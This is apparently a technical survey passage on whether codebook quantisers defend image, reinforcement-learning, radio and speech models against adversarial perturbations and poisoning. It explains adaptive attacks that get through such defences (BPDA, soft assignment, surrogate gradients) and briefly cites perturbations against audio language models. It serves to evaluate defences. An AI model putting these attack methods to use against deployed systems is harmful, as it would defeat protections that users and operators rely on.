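The attackers, however, did not know about the purifier. Branch and colleagues describe the quantiser as a bottleneck that "attackers cannot bypass", but they did not test a poison designed to get through it. For example, an attacker using Gradient Matching could pass each poisoned image through the purifier before comparing gradients, and use a surrogate gradient for the rounding step.

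### Accurate reconstructions and removed perturbations

A reconstruction quality above 40 decibels, which means a typical error of at most 2.55 colour steps, seems to conflict with the claim that the purifier removes perturbations. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square error)

A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8 steps has a PSNR of 20 log₁₀(255/8), or only about 30 decibels.

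The two claims are compatible if the 2.55 steps are measured from the clean image. A purifier could then receive an image 8 steps from the clean one and return an image only 2.55 steps away, having removed most of the perturbation. The claims conflict if the distance is measured from the poisoned image, because a reconstruction within 2.55 steps of that image would still be at least 5.45 steps from the clean one and would keep most of the perturbation.

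Branch and colleagues do not say which image they used for comparison. Since 99% of the training images are clean, an average over the whole set would mostly measure how well the purifier reproduces clean images. That average would be consistent with either outcome for the poisoned images.

For PureGen, Bhat and colleagues made the more useful measurement of how far each purified image was from its clean original and from the poisoned version. After about 150 steps of the energy-based method, or 75 of the diffusion method, the purified image was closer to the clean original. The same comparison for PureVQ-GAN would show directly whether it removes the perturbation.

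Memorisation might explain how a 576-bit code could reach a PSNR of 40 decibels. The largest purifier has 300 million parameters, whereas CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 154 million colour values. A network that large might have partly memorised the training images, in which case its PSNR would be lower on new ones.

### JPEG and learned compressors at test time

JPEG's success against poisoning is a poor predictor of its robustness at test time. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed JPEG and several learned compressors in front of an unchanged ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet. The learned compressors are autoencoders that round each latent number separately instead of looking up codewords.

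When the attacker ran PGD against the classifier alone, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 60.76% with JPEG and between 27.16% and 57.59% with the learned compressors. Hyperprior had the lowest accuracy under attack but the highest clean accuracy, 78.73%. It probably reproduced the images so faithfully that it preserved much of the perturbation, which is a risk with any purifier that reaches a high PSNR.

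Accuracy fell to 0.24% against the best attack that took JPEG into account. A purifier that does well against attacks that ignore it can therefore have almost no robustness to attacks that account for it. So far, PureVQ-GAN has been tested only against attacks that ignore the purifier.

Räber and colleagues found that realism, or how closely reconstructions resemble natural images, helped. PureVQ-GAN's discriminator encourages the same property. Raising the realism setting of one compressor, CRDR, increased accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255 from 8.60% to 21.18%. Part of this gain came from better classification in general, since clean accuracy also rose, from 46.02% to 61.72%. A longer attack of 400 steps reduced accuracy to 1.52% at the lower realism setting and 6.46% at the higher one.

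These compressors are also less useful for classifiers that are already robust. When Räber and colleagues put the high-realism version of CRDR in front of 11 leading robust classifiers, accuracy fell for every one.

### VQUNet

VQUNet is a codebook purifier designed to defend against test-time attacks. It appears in Zhixun He's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Defense Frameworks Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, and in a conference paper from the same year.

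VQUNet is based on the U-Net, an autoencoder with skip connections. These carry features from the encoder's early layers directly to the matching decoder layers, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the narrow middle. VQUNet adds a quantiser with its own codebook at each depth, so the decoder combines coarse codewords from the deep layers with finer ones from the shallow layers.

The size of each codebook is the number of positions at that depth multiplied by the number of classes, so a layer with 64 positions would have 640 codewords for a ten-class dataset. To spread the codewords out, training assigns each one to a class and a position, and repeatedly moves it towards the average codeword chosen at that position for images of that class.

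The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images attacked with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. Half the attacked images came from attacks on the target classifier, a Wide ResNet, and half from attacks on three DenseNets, which have a different architecture. None of the attacks was adapted to VQUNet.

Every attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy below 10%. Graphs covering a range of budgets show VQUNet ahead of three other purifiers under all four attacks on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, it stayed at or above 90% throughout, and none of the others did. It also had the highest accuracy on clean images:

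| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean | Fashion-MNIST, clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 94.31% |
| VQUNet | 93.08% | 93.39% |
| Defense-CycleGAN | 91.78% | 93.13% |
| HFL-VAE | 86.51% | 92.81% |
| Defense-VAE | 78.84% | 92.83% |

Two of the three defences compared with VQUNet, Defense-CycleGAN and HFL-VAE, are earlier work from the same dissertation, so Defense-VAE is the only outside comparison. The setup also calls for retraining the classifier on purified images. If the attacks used the classifier's original weights, retraining alone could have made them less effective. The dissertation reports a test of HFL-VAE, but not of VQUNet, against an attacker with access to the whole defence.

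### Whether skip connections let perturbations through

A perturbation can bypass the codebook through a skip connection that carries unquantised features. This could happen in *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (2022), which quantises only the middle of a U-Net and makes the skip connections optional. VQUNet prevents this by quantising the skip connections too, but a perturbation may still bypass its coarse codebooks by passing through the shallow ones.

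Earlier experiments with Defense-CycleGAN, which also uses a U-Net, show how much information these skip connections can carry. With all four in place, the differences between clean images and their reconstructions, summed over all colour values, came to 54.3. Removing the connections one after another raised the total to 103.9, 225.9, 358.6 and finally 518.8. Much of the detail that keeps clean accuracy high therefore comes from the shallow layers, where an attacker's changes are also more likely to survive.

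The shallow codebooks can carry a lot of information. If VQUNet's first quantiser worked on a 16 by 16 grid, for example, the sizing rule would give it 2,560 codewords. Its code would then take about 2,900 bits, five times as many as PureVQ-GAN uses for a whole image.

Measurements under FGSM fit this concern. At shallow depths, a larger share of codewords changed than at deep ones, and features shifted more both before and after rounding. At every depth, the share of changed codewords rose quickly at small budgets and then levelled off. Zhixun He takes this as a sign that quantisation limits large perturbations, but it could also mean that the codewords easiest to change had already changed.

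These measurements don't show which codewords caused the remaining errors. An experimenter could find out by replacing the attacked input's codewords with the clean input's, one depth at a time, and checking whether the classifier's prediction becomes correct.

### Taking only the quantiser away

Isolating the effect of a codebook requires comparing a purifier with the same network without its quantiser. The VQUNet study includes this comparison, but only for reconstructions and internal features. Under FGSM, the version with quantisers produced images closer to the clean originals, and its encoder outputs changed less.

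The first result is direct evidence that the quantisers helped to restore the images. The second is harder to interpret, because VQUNet's training keeps encoder outputs near the codewords, while nothing fixes their scale in the network without quantisers. Larger shifts in that network could simply reflect larger encoder outputs. The study gives no classification accuracy for the version without quantisers, so how many correct predictions the quantisers saved is unknown.

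No study of image purifiers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled this gap. In the closest recent test, which used radio signals, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic placed either a VQ-VAE or a continuous variational autoencoder (VAE), which has no codebook, in front of the same classifier. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy with the VAE fell to 84% under FGSM and 54% under PGD, while the undefended classifier fell to about 33% under PGD. With the VQ-VAE, accuracy stayed above 95% under both attacks for small to medium budgets.

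That is a large difference, but the codebook may not account for all of it. A VAE is normally trained to make its latent vectors follow a bell curve, which can blur reconstructions even without an attack. The VQ-VAE also draws its codewords at random, which may itself have disrupted the perturbations. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic point out that bypassing the quantiser would turn their VQ-VAE into an ordinary autoencoder. That would have been a cleaner control, but of the two controls they report results only for the VAE.

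Their codebooks generally gave better protection and accuracy with at least 128 codewords, whereas 64 were enough for PureVQ-GAN to stop the poisoning attacks. Results may also depend on the model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked several image tokenisers, reconstructed the attacked images and found large differences between the tokenisers, so a controlled comparison on one codebook model would need repeating on others.

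## Models trained with the quantiser in place

When a model is trained on quantised vectors, the input does not need to be reconstructed, and the model can adapt to the information that quantisation discards. A purifier, by contrast, has to reconstruct its input well enough for a classifier trained on ordinary inputs.

### Rounding what an agent observes

Some of the most detailed experiments on this come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns each observation of the world into an action. In the attack setting of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), the attacker changes only the observation, and the world still evolves from its true state. For example, a simulated robot may misjudge the angle of its knee, but the attack doesn't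 change the actual angle.

Luu and colleagues place the quantiser between the observation and the policy, without an encoder, both in training and at test time. It rounds each number in the observation, such as a joint angle or speed, to the nearest codeword in that number's own small codebook. They avoid one shared codebook because raw observations, unlike an encoder's outputs, cannot adapt to the codewords. During training, each codeword moves towards the observed values nearest to it. These updates continue as the agent learns, because an agent that can run visits different states from one that keeps falling over.

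Luu and colleagues justify the design with a bound on the damage an attack can do. Let V(s) be the future reward the agent can expect from state s, V′(s) the same quantity under the worst attack, and T the rounding step. Then

max over s of [V(s) − V′(s)] ≤ ζ · max over s and s̃ of ||T(s) − T(s̃)||

where s̃ is any observation within the attacker's budget of s. A companion study, by Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, derives a bound of this form in four steps:

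1. The lost reward is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits that change in terms of a KL divergence.
3. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed size to an average action, the divergence depends only on how far the average moves.
4. A policy with Lipschitz constant K moves its average action by at most K times the change in its rounded input.

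The constant ζ grows with K, so the bound can be very loose for an ordinary network.

The bound also does not prove that rounding helps. It applies to the worst state, which for a quantiser lies at the edge of a cell. If codewords are 0.1 apart and the budget is 0.05, a number can change by at most 0.05 before rounding, but its rounded value can change by 0.1, which doubles the bound.

In the experiments, performance tended to fall further when a larger difference remained after rounding. The rank correlations between the difference and the performance lost were 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Some of this correlation would be expected with any defence, because stronger attacks increase both.

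On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the robustness score (higher is better) was 68.4 with learned codebooks, 60.4 with evenly spaced levels and 55.7 with no quantiser. On Ant, which has four legs, the scores were 53.2, 44.7 and 44.8. Even spacing did not help on Ant, so the whole gain there came from fitting the codewords to the data. Chen and colleagues found no advantage from fitting under attack when they compared a large fitted colour codebook with an even grid.

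The defence failed in Pong, a video game that the agent sees as pixels, at a budget of 10/255. This is a little surprising, because Pong's screen has only a few flat colours, like the black and white of MNIST. The other failure was in InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Luu and colleagues had combined the quantiser with training that makes the policy smoother, and this failed under the Min Q attack, which steers the agent towards the action with the lowest predicted reward. The two methods may conflict, since smoothness limits the effect of small changes and a quantiser can turn a small change into a large one.

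### How the attacks passed the quantiser

Luu and colleagues train with the straight-through estimator but do not say whether their attacks also used it, so the scores above may come from attacks that did not account for the quantiser.

Luu, Kang and colleagues tested their quantiser against both quantiser-unaware and quantiser-aware attackers. It rounds each observation as a whole to the nearest of 100,000 to 500,000 codewords, found by k-means clustering. The unaware attacker follows the policy's gradient at the unrounded observation, while the aware attacker uses the straight-through estimator to follow the gradient at the codeword.

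The table shows average returns (total reward per episode) under two of the attacks. Action Diff uses ten steps of PGD to make the agent's action as different as possible from its normal one. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to choose the perturbations. Reacher is a robot arm task whose returns are always negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | No quantiser: clean | No quantiser: PA-AD | Codebook: clean | Codebook: Action Diff, unaware / aware | Codebook: PA-AD, unaware / aware |
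|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6859 | −962 | 4785 | 4667 / 4699 | 4569 / 4103 |
| Hopper | 3476 | 1028 | 3253 | 3177 / 2947 | 2997 / 2634 |
| Walker2d | 6242 | 1782 | 5455 | 5400 / 5560 | 5211 / 5193 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 188 | 1000 | 738 / 820 | 703 / 597 |
| Reacher | −3.68 | −21.36 | −4.46 | −19.02 / −15.83 | −14.10 / −14.90 |

On Ant, the quantised agent kept 86% of its clean return against the quantiser-aware PA-AD attacker, while the undefended agent's return was negative. The quantised agent's clean return was lower than the undefended agent's by 30% on Ant, 6% on Hopper and 13% on Walker2d.

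The Action Diff results are suspicious. On four of the five tasks, the attack did less damage when it took the quantiser into account. The differences are mostly smaller than the variation between runs, but an attacker who knows about the quantiser can always use the attack that ignores it, and so should do at least as well. The likely cause is the attack's objective, which measures how much the policy's output differs between T(s) and T(s̃). When both observations round to the same codeword, that difference is zero, which is its minimum, so the straight-through estimator passes back a zero gradient. The attack can then make progress only if it happens to start in another cell. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got stronger attacks on image tokenisers by measuring the shift before rounding.

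PA-AD gives better evidence because it is trained to lower the agent's return. It was more effective on all five tasks when it used knowledge of the quantiser, but the quantised agents still did much better than the undefended ones. They also compared well with agents designed for robustness. Against PA-AD on Ant, the quantised agent had a return of 4103, compared with 2986 for an agent trained against a learned attacker and 1021 for one trained for smoothness. Without an attack, both of those agents had higher returns than the quantised agent, at 5469 and 6626 respectively.

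It is less clear why the codebook works. Rounding to evenly spaced levels cannot work by erasing the perturbation. In InvertedPendulum, the levels were 0.05 apart and the perturbation budget was 0.3, so an attacker could move every number by about six levels in either direction. Rounding still raised the return under the quantiser-unaware PA-AD attack from 188 to 789. The return was only 223 under the quantiser-aware version, which suggests that rounding had mostly disrupted an attack designed for a system without the quantiser.

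The learned codebook kept most of its advantage in the same comparison, falling from 703 to 597. Its cells may be large enough to erase many perturbations, but Luu, Kang and colleagues do not report how often an attack changed the codeword. Or the policy may have learned to tolerate rounding errors, because every observation in training contained one. An attack that moves an observation to a neighbouring codeword would then cause an error similar in size to those in training. Training an agent on observations with random noise as large as the rounding error would help distinguish these explanations.

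### A quantiser inside a radio classifier

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also train a model on quantised vectors, but theirs has an encoder in front of the quantiser. Their built-in design classifies radio signals directly from the codewords. They derive its loss from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. In outline, the loss is

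L = classification error + β (KL + commitment loss + codebook loss)

The KL term compares the probabilities with which the quantiser draws each codeword for a given signal with a uniform distribution over all N codewords. It equals log N minus the entropy of the draw, so it is zero when every codeword is equally likely and the draw carries no information about the signal. The commitment loss makes the draw nearly certain because it moves clean vectors towards codewords, and a vector on top of one codeword is usually much closer to it than to any other. Training therefore balances closeness to a codeword against a penalty on nearly certain draws.

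The purifier uses the same kind of loss, but with reconstruction error instead of classification error. The table shows accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 and the network whose weights appear in the attack formula.

| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Network attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | about 33% | plain classifier |
| Classifier with built-in quantiser | about 90% | classifier with built-in quantiser |
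| VQ-VAE purifier, then plain classifier | over 95% | plain classifier |
| Continuous VAE purifier, then plain classifier | 54% | plain classifier |

On clean signals, the built-in quantiser lowers accuracy only slightly, from 100% for the plain classifier to 99.47%. The plain classifier is also slightly more accurate at the smallest attack budgets.

The purifier recovered slightly more accuracy than the built-in quantiser, even though its codewords shifted more in both Hamming distance and set distance. The training tasks may explain the larger shifts. A code needs fewer than three bits to distinguish six signal types, so the built-in encoder can learn to ignore most of the detail in a waveform. The purifier's encoder has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the waveform, so its codewords are likely to reflect some of the perturbation too.

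A changed codeword probably does more harm when the quantiser is built into the classifier than when it is a separate purifier. An attacker targeting the built-in design uses the quantised classifier's own weights, so the few codewords that change tend to be ones that matter for the label. In the purifier, codewords change as a side effect of an attack on another network. The decoder then turns them into a slightly different waveform, which the plain classifier may still classify correctly.

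The comparison does not show that the purifier is more robust, because the two designs were tested against different attacks. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also chose the codebook's dimensions to suit the purifier, and they suggest that the built-in version may need longer training. The ranking also varies with the signal. The purifier did better on 32QAM-X and the built-in quantiser on 16PSK, two schemes for encoding bits in a radio wave.

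The 90% for the built-in quantiser may be too high, partly because the quantiser draws codewords at random. The gradient therefore changes from one run to the next, which makes the quantiser hard to attack with plain PGD. Zhang and Liang averaged over 100 draws at each step when they attacked their randomised defence, but the radio attack formula contains no averaging.

The attacker also needs a surrogate gradient for the draw of a codeword. Training uses Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to each codeword's score and outputs a weighted blend of codewords instead of a single one. The blend changes smoothly with the encoder's output, so it has a gradient. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic do not specify whether the attack used the same method. Even if it did, the gradient could be tiny. When the nearest codeword's squared distance is smaller than the runner-up's by 10, the odds between them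 are about 22,000 to 1, and the blend is almost always close to a single codeword. Small changes to the signal then barely affect the blend, and PGD may stall well short of the boundary.

### How large the codebook should be

The number of codewords is a poor guide to how coarsely a model rounds. Luu and colleagues called their codebooks small, but eight codewords for each of the 17 numbers in a Walker2d observation would allow 8^17 combinations, or about 2.3 quadrillion, which is 51 bits per observation. The whole-observation codebook for the same robot has 100,000 entries and carries less than 17 bits. On Ant, with 111 numbers, the corresponding figures are 333 bits and 19, which may be why the whole-observation codebook reduces clean return so much there.

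Luu, Kang and colleagues tried a range of whole-observation codebook sizes on Reacher and found that robustness stayed about the same. Their search for that kind of task ran from 50,000 to 500,000 codewords, a tenfold range that amounts to only 3.3 bits. Because robustness was unaffected and large codebooks are slow to search, they recommend starting small and enlarging the codebook only as needed. On Ant, the codebook increased training time from 5.28 to 10.54 hours per million steps. With evenly spaced levels on Hopper, the choice of spacing mattered more. At a spacing of 0.05 the agent was about as fragile as one with no quantiser, and at very wide spacings it performed badly even without an attack.

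In the radio experiments, the length of the codewords matters as well as their number. The encoder produces 32,768 numbers, which the quantiser cuts into pieces as long as a codeword. With 128 codewords of length 512, this gives 64 pieces and a 448-bit code. Shortening the codewords to 64 numbers gives 512 pieces and 3,584 bits, eight times as many. Doubling the number of codewords instead adds only one bit per piece. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tested combinations from 64 codewords of length 64 up to 256 of length 512. Codebooks with at least 128 codewords generally worked best, but the effect of length depended on the number of codewords in a way they could not yet explain.

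*Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* reports that codecs with an intermediate number of codebooks struck the best balance in speech recognition.

### Codebooks that let unrounded features through

*The LESCI Layer* (Denk and Pfisterer, 2018) proposes adding a quantiser to a classifier after training. Its codewords are individual activations, not averages, that correctly classified examples produced at the chosen layer, each stored with its label. The quantiser is meant to replace a slightly perturbed activation with one that the rest of the network is known to classify correctly.

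An activation can contain more than 100,000 numbers, and two activations from the same class may be far apart. The layer therefore measures distances after principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. It then finds the k nearest codewords. If a large enough share of them have the same label, the classifier outputs that label. Otherwise the activation continues through the network unchanged.

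An attacker can defeat this last rule in two ways. They can move the activation into a region where most of the stored examples belong to another class, or into one with mixed labels, where the layer does nothing, and then fool the remaining layers as usual.

Denk and Pfisterer report no experiments, but they identify a difficulty in choosing where to put the layer. Images of the same class have little in common near the input and lie close together near the output, but the perturbation also grows as it passes through the network. *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for nearest-prototype classifiers. Moving them into a deep network's embedding space raises accuracy but removes their robustness. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant restores some of that robustness.

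Yang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Vector Quantization with Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning*, trained a classifier with its codebook in place to cope with corrupted photographs. They trained on clean images and on images with 15 types of damage, including noise, blur and fog. All the images shared a codebook of 10,000 vectors, so a foggy photograph of a dog and a clear one might receive the same codeword. The table compares ways of using the codewords. Corruption error is relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, and lower is better.

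| What the later layers receive | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, no codebook | 73.1% | 53.7 |
| Codeword only | 74.3% | 50.1 |
| Codeword added to the features | 74.7% | 48.9 |
| Codeword alongside the features | 76.2% | 45.7 |
| The same, with a self-attention module | 76.6% | 43.1 |

The codebook forms a bottleneck only when the codeword replaces the features, and this replacement accounts for 3.6 of the 10.6 points of improvement. The rest came from also letting the original features through and from a module that reweights the combined features. Letting the original features through works for fog and noise, which are not chosen to fool the model, but it also lets an attacker bypass the quantiser, just as an unquantised skip connection would.

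Yang and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel. They describe it as adversarial, but no one optimised a perturbation against the codebook. Accuracy on these images rose from 0.0% to 3.7%.

Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested a similar addition under attack, on chest X-rays. They kept four pretrained encoders fixed and trained only the later layers on clean images, with and without a codebook of 128 vectors. The tests used noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and two attacks that query the model without using its gradients. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with a disease above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The perturbed scores average the five tests at their strongest settings.

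| Encoder | No codebook: clean | No codebook: perturbed | Codebook: clean | Codebook: perturbed | No codebook, fine-tuned on perturbed images: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With every encoder, the codebook version lost more of its clean score under perturbation (9% to 21%) than the other version did (3% to 11%). Mansur and colleagues conclude that a discrete bottleneck is not enough without training on perturbed images. With CheXWorld, however, the codebook version scored higher under perturbation than the other version did on clean images. Besides the codebook, the two versions differ in that one keeps a grid of positions and the other averages them into a single vector. Their test sets also differed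 in size, with 3,000 and 1,000 images.

More importantly, this model has no discrete bottleneck, because it adds the unrounded features back to the codewords after rounding. The classifier therefore receives the perturbation even when every codeword stays the same. The results are evidence against that design, but they don't show how a classifier that received only the codewords would have performed.

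## Attacks that optimise through the quantiser

If a classifier receives only codewords, its loss has zero gradient with respect to the unquantised input almost everywhere, so PGD leaves the input where it started. Measured accuracy is then nearly the same with the attack as without it. This doesn't show that the classifier is robust, because a better search might still find a perturbation that works.

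Räber and colleagues placed image compressors in front of a ResNet-50 classifier and found that one of them, Hyperprior, gave gradients that were useless to an attacker. Accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under a PGD attack that followed those gradients at a budget of 4/255. As a check, they replaced the gradients with random numbers. After 400 steps at 8/255, accuracy was 78.74% with random numbers and 79.18% with the real gradients. An attack with a substitute gradient cut accuracy at 4/255 to 0.98%.

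### Keeping the rounding and replacing its gradient

A lack of useful gradients is usually called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Their remedy for steps such as rounding is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which generalises the straight-through estimator. The attacker keeps the real rounding on the forward pass, so the loss is computed on the actual defence, and replaces the rounding on the backward pass with any smooth function that behaves similarly.

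If a purifier C returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker can then use

∇ₓ f(C(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at C(x)

The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the gradient is accurate enough to find adversarial examples.

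BPDA keeps the real rounding on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function on both passes, which amounts to attacking a different network, and this was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding from about 80% to 30%, while an adversarially trained model without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoded model did worse because it had been trained only against a weaker attack.

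The identity can replace the quantiser alone or a whole purifier when gradients are computed. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach, though to train classifiers rather than to attack a defence. It generates training images whose codewords have been changed to make the images harder to classify. Copying the gradient across only the quantiser would still require backpropagating through the encoder and decoder, which takes more than three times the memory and computation. The paper therefore copies the gradient across the entire autoencoder, on the grounds that the reconstructions closely match the inputs. Training on these images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM from 12.19% to 30.66% with no loss of clean accuracy. However, the shortcut ignores everything the encoder and decoder do to a perturbation.

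### Soft assignment

The identity also ignores where the codewords are. Soft assignment takes them into account by replacing the nearest codeword with a blend of all of them, weighted by closeness:

w_j = exp(−||z − e_j||² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−||z − e_k||² / τ)

soft output = Σ_j w_j e_j

The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the nearest codeword. As τ approaches zero, that codeword gets all the weight and the blend becomes ordinary rounding.

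The difference shows up with the two codewords used earlier, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a clean vector at (0.5, 0). Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit the quantiser's output moves right and by 5 for each unit it moves up. With the identity, the attacker receives this slope, (1, 5), unchanged and pushes the vector mostly upwards, where there are no codewords. The vector would have to travel 7.6 units in that direction to reach the boundary, although the margin is only 1.5. If the attacker can shift the vector by at most 2, it ends at about (0.89, 1.96), still rounds to (0, 0), and leaves the loss unchanged.

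With soft assignment and two codewords, the gradient is

(2/τ) · w₁w₂ · [(e₂ − e₁) · g] · (e₂ − e₁)

where g is the slope of the loss at the blend. This gradient always lies along the line joining the codewords. At τ = 4 the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the gradient is (0.36, 0). The attacker now pushes the vector straight towards the rival codeword and crosses the boundary after 1.5 units, within the limit of 2.

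The factor w₁w₂ is also larger for vectors closer to the boundary. It is about 0.045 for the vector at (0.5, 0) and 0.24 for one at (1.8, 0). In a representation with many positions, soft assignment therefore directs the attack towards positions where a small change would switch the vector to another codeword.

The attacker must choose the temperature carefully. At τ = 0.1 the rival's weight in this example is about 10⁻⁵², which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes again. At τ = 100 the weights are nearly equal and the blend is at (1.88, 0), which the real quantiser never outputs. The right temperature also depends on the scale of the latent space. Doubling all the distances quadruples their squares, so τ must be four times as large to give the same weights.

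### Signs that an attack has failed

An attack should never become less successful when the attacker gains knowledge or a larger budget. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, most of which follow from this:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients works better than one that has it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
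- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- Increasing the budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Perturbations made for a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access left it at 80%. A defence can be weak without showing any of these signs, because every attack tried may have failed for the same reason.

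### Speech recognisers behind neural codecs

Prescott and colleagues compared quantiser-unaware attacks, BPDA and soft assignment on the same defence. They placed three neural audio codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of two speech recognisers (Whisper and wav2vec 2.0) and varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. They did not retrain any models.

The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The unaware attack ran on 1,000 recordings and the two aware attacks on 500 of those. Each attack took 100 steps. Budgets are fractions of a waveform's maximum amplitude, so ε = 0.001 allows each sample to change by up to a thousandth of that maximum. Prescott and colleagues measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the correct transcript and can exceed 100%.

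The BPDA attack treated the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass and averaged the loss over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording at each step. The soft-assignment attack computed real gradients through the encoder and decoder and blended the codewords at every stage of the residual quantiser, lowering τ from about 1.0 to 0.1 during the attack. The final measurements always used ordinary rounding to the nearest codeword.

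The table gives word error rates under the unaware and identity-gradient attacks, for codecs at similar bitrates. MP3 and Opus are conventional compressors.

| Defence | Whisper: unaware, ε = 0.001 | Whisper: identity, ε = 0.005 | Whisper: identity, ε = 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0: unaware, ε = 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0: identity, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | – | – | 10.06% | – |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 107.46% | 17.51% | 21.50% |
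| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 55.08% | 16.66% | 21.85% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 7.10% | 24.66% | 5.67% | 6.93% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 7.03% | 16.09% | 6.28% | 5.66% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 7.04% | 23.15% | 5.17% | 5.22% |

The neural codecs cut Whisper's error rate under the unaware attack from 38.46% to between 8.94% and 11.07%, compared with 5.25% on clean speech without a codec. MP3 and Opus help Whisper less, and wav2vec 2.0 does worse with them than with no defence. Error rates under this attack also tend to fall and then rise as the number of codebooks grows, so an engineer might reasonably choose a codec with a mid-range number of codebooks.

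The identity-gradient results look even better for the defence, probably because the attack was weak. With five times the budget and knowledge of the codec, the attacker raised Whisper's error rate to only about 7%, less than reusing the unaware perturbations from the smaller budget would have done. Prescott and colleagues also tracked the loss that the attacker was trying to increase, and found that it rose only modestly under the identity gradient but much further under soft assignment.

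Soft assignment substantially raised the error rates of codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks at ε = 0.005, though Prescott and colleagues plot these results without giving exact values. The apparent advantage of a moderate number largely disappeared, which suggests it was a product of the attack used to find it. The error rate often fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks increased, with DAC and Whisper among the exceptions.

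The reason the identity gradient did so badly is less clear. Prescott and colleagues blame its failure to account for how the quantiser chooses codewords. But it also skips the encoder and decoder, while their soft-assignment attack goes through both. They did not test the obvious intermediate attack, which replaces only the quantiser with the identity. The identity also assumes that the codec's output is close to its input, so it may have failed partly because the codec reproduces how speech sounds without matching the waveform sample by sample. MP3 usually follows the waveform more closely, which might explain why the same gradient worked so well against it.

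The soft-assignment results probably don't represent the worst case either. Prescott and colleagues used the same untuned temperature schedule for every codec, although the codecs' latent spaces differ in scale. They also used the blend on the forward pass, which Athalye and colleagues had found could weaken an attack, although lowering τ brings the blend closer to the quantiser's actual output. All the attacks were untargeted, so any wrong transcript counted as a success, and the error rates don't measure how easily an attacker could make a recogniser output a chosen sentence.

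*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that perturbations made in a codec's latent space can survive compression, because the codec is built to preserve that representation.

### Choosing a surrogate for image compressors

Räber and colleagues found similar differences between surrogates on images. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255. "Own gradients" means gradients computed through the compressor or, for JPEG, through a smooth version of it. "Imitation" means gradients from a separate U-Net trained to reproduce the compressor's output.

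| Compressor | Clean | Unaware attack | Own gradients | Identity | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 9.01% | 27.24% | 4.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

No surrogate worked best against every compressor. The identity worked very well against Hyperprior, which probably changes images little. It worked poorly against CRDR at its high-realism setting, which adds plausible detail that was not in the original. Testing CRDR with the identity alone would have given an accuracy of 50.77%, more than twice the accuracy under attacks that used the compressor's own gradients.

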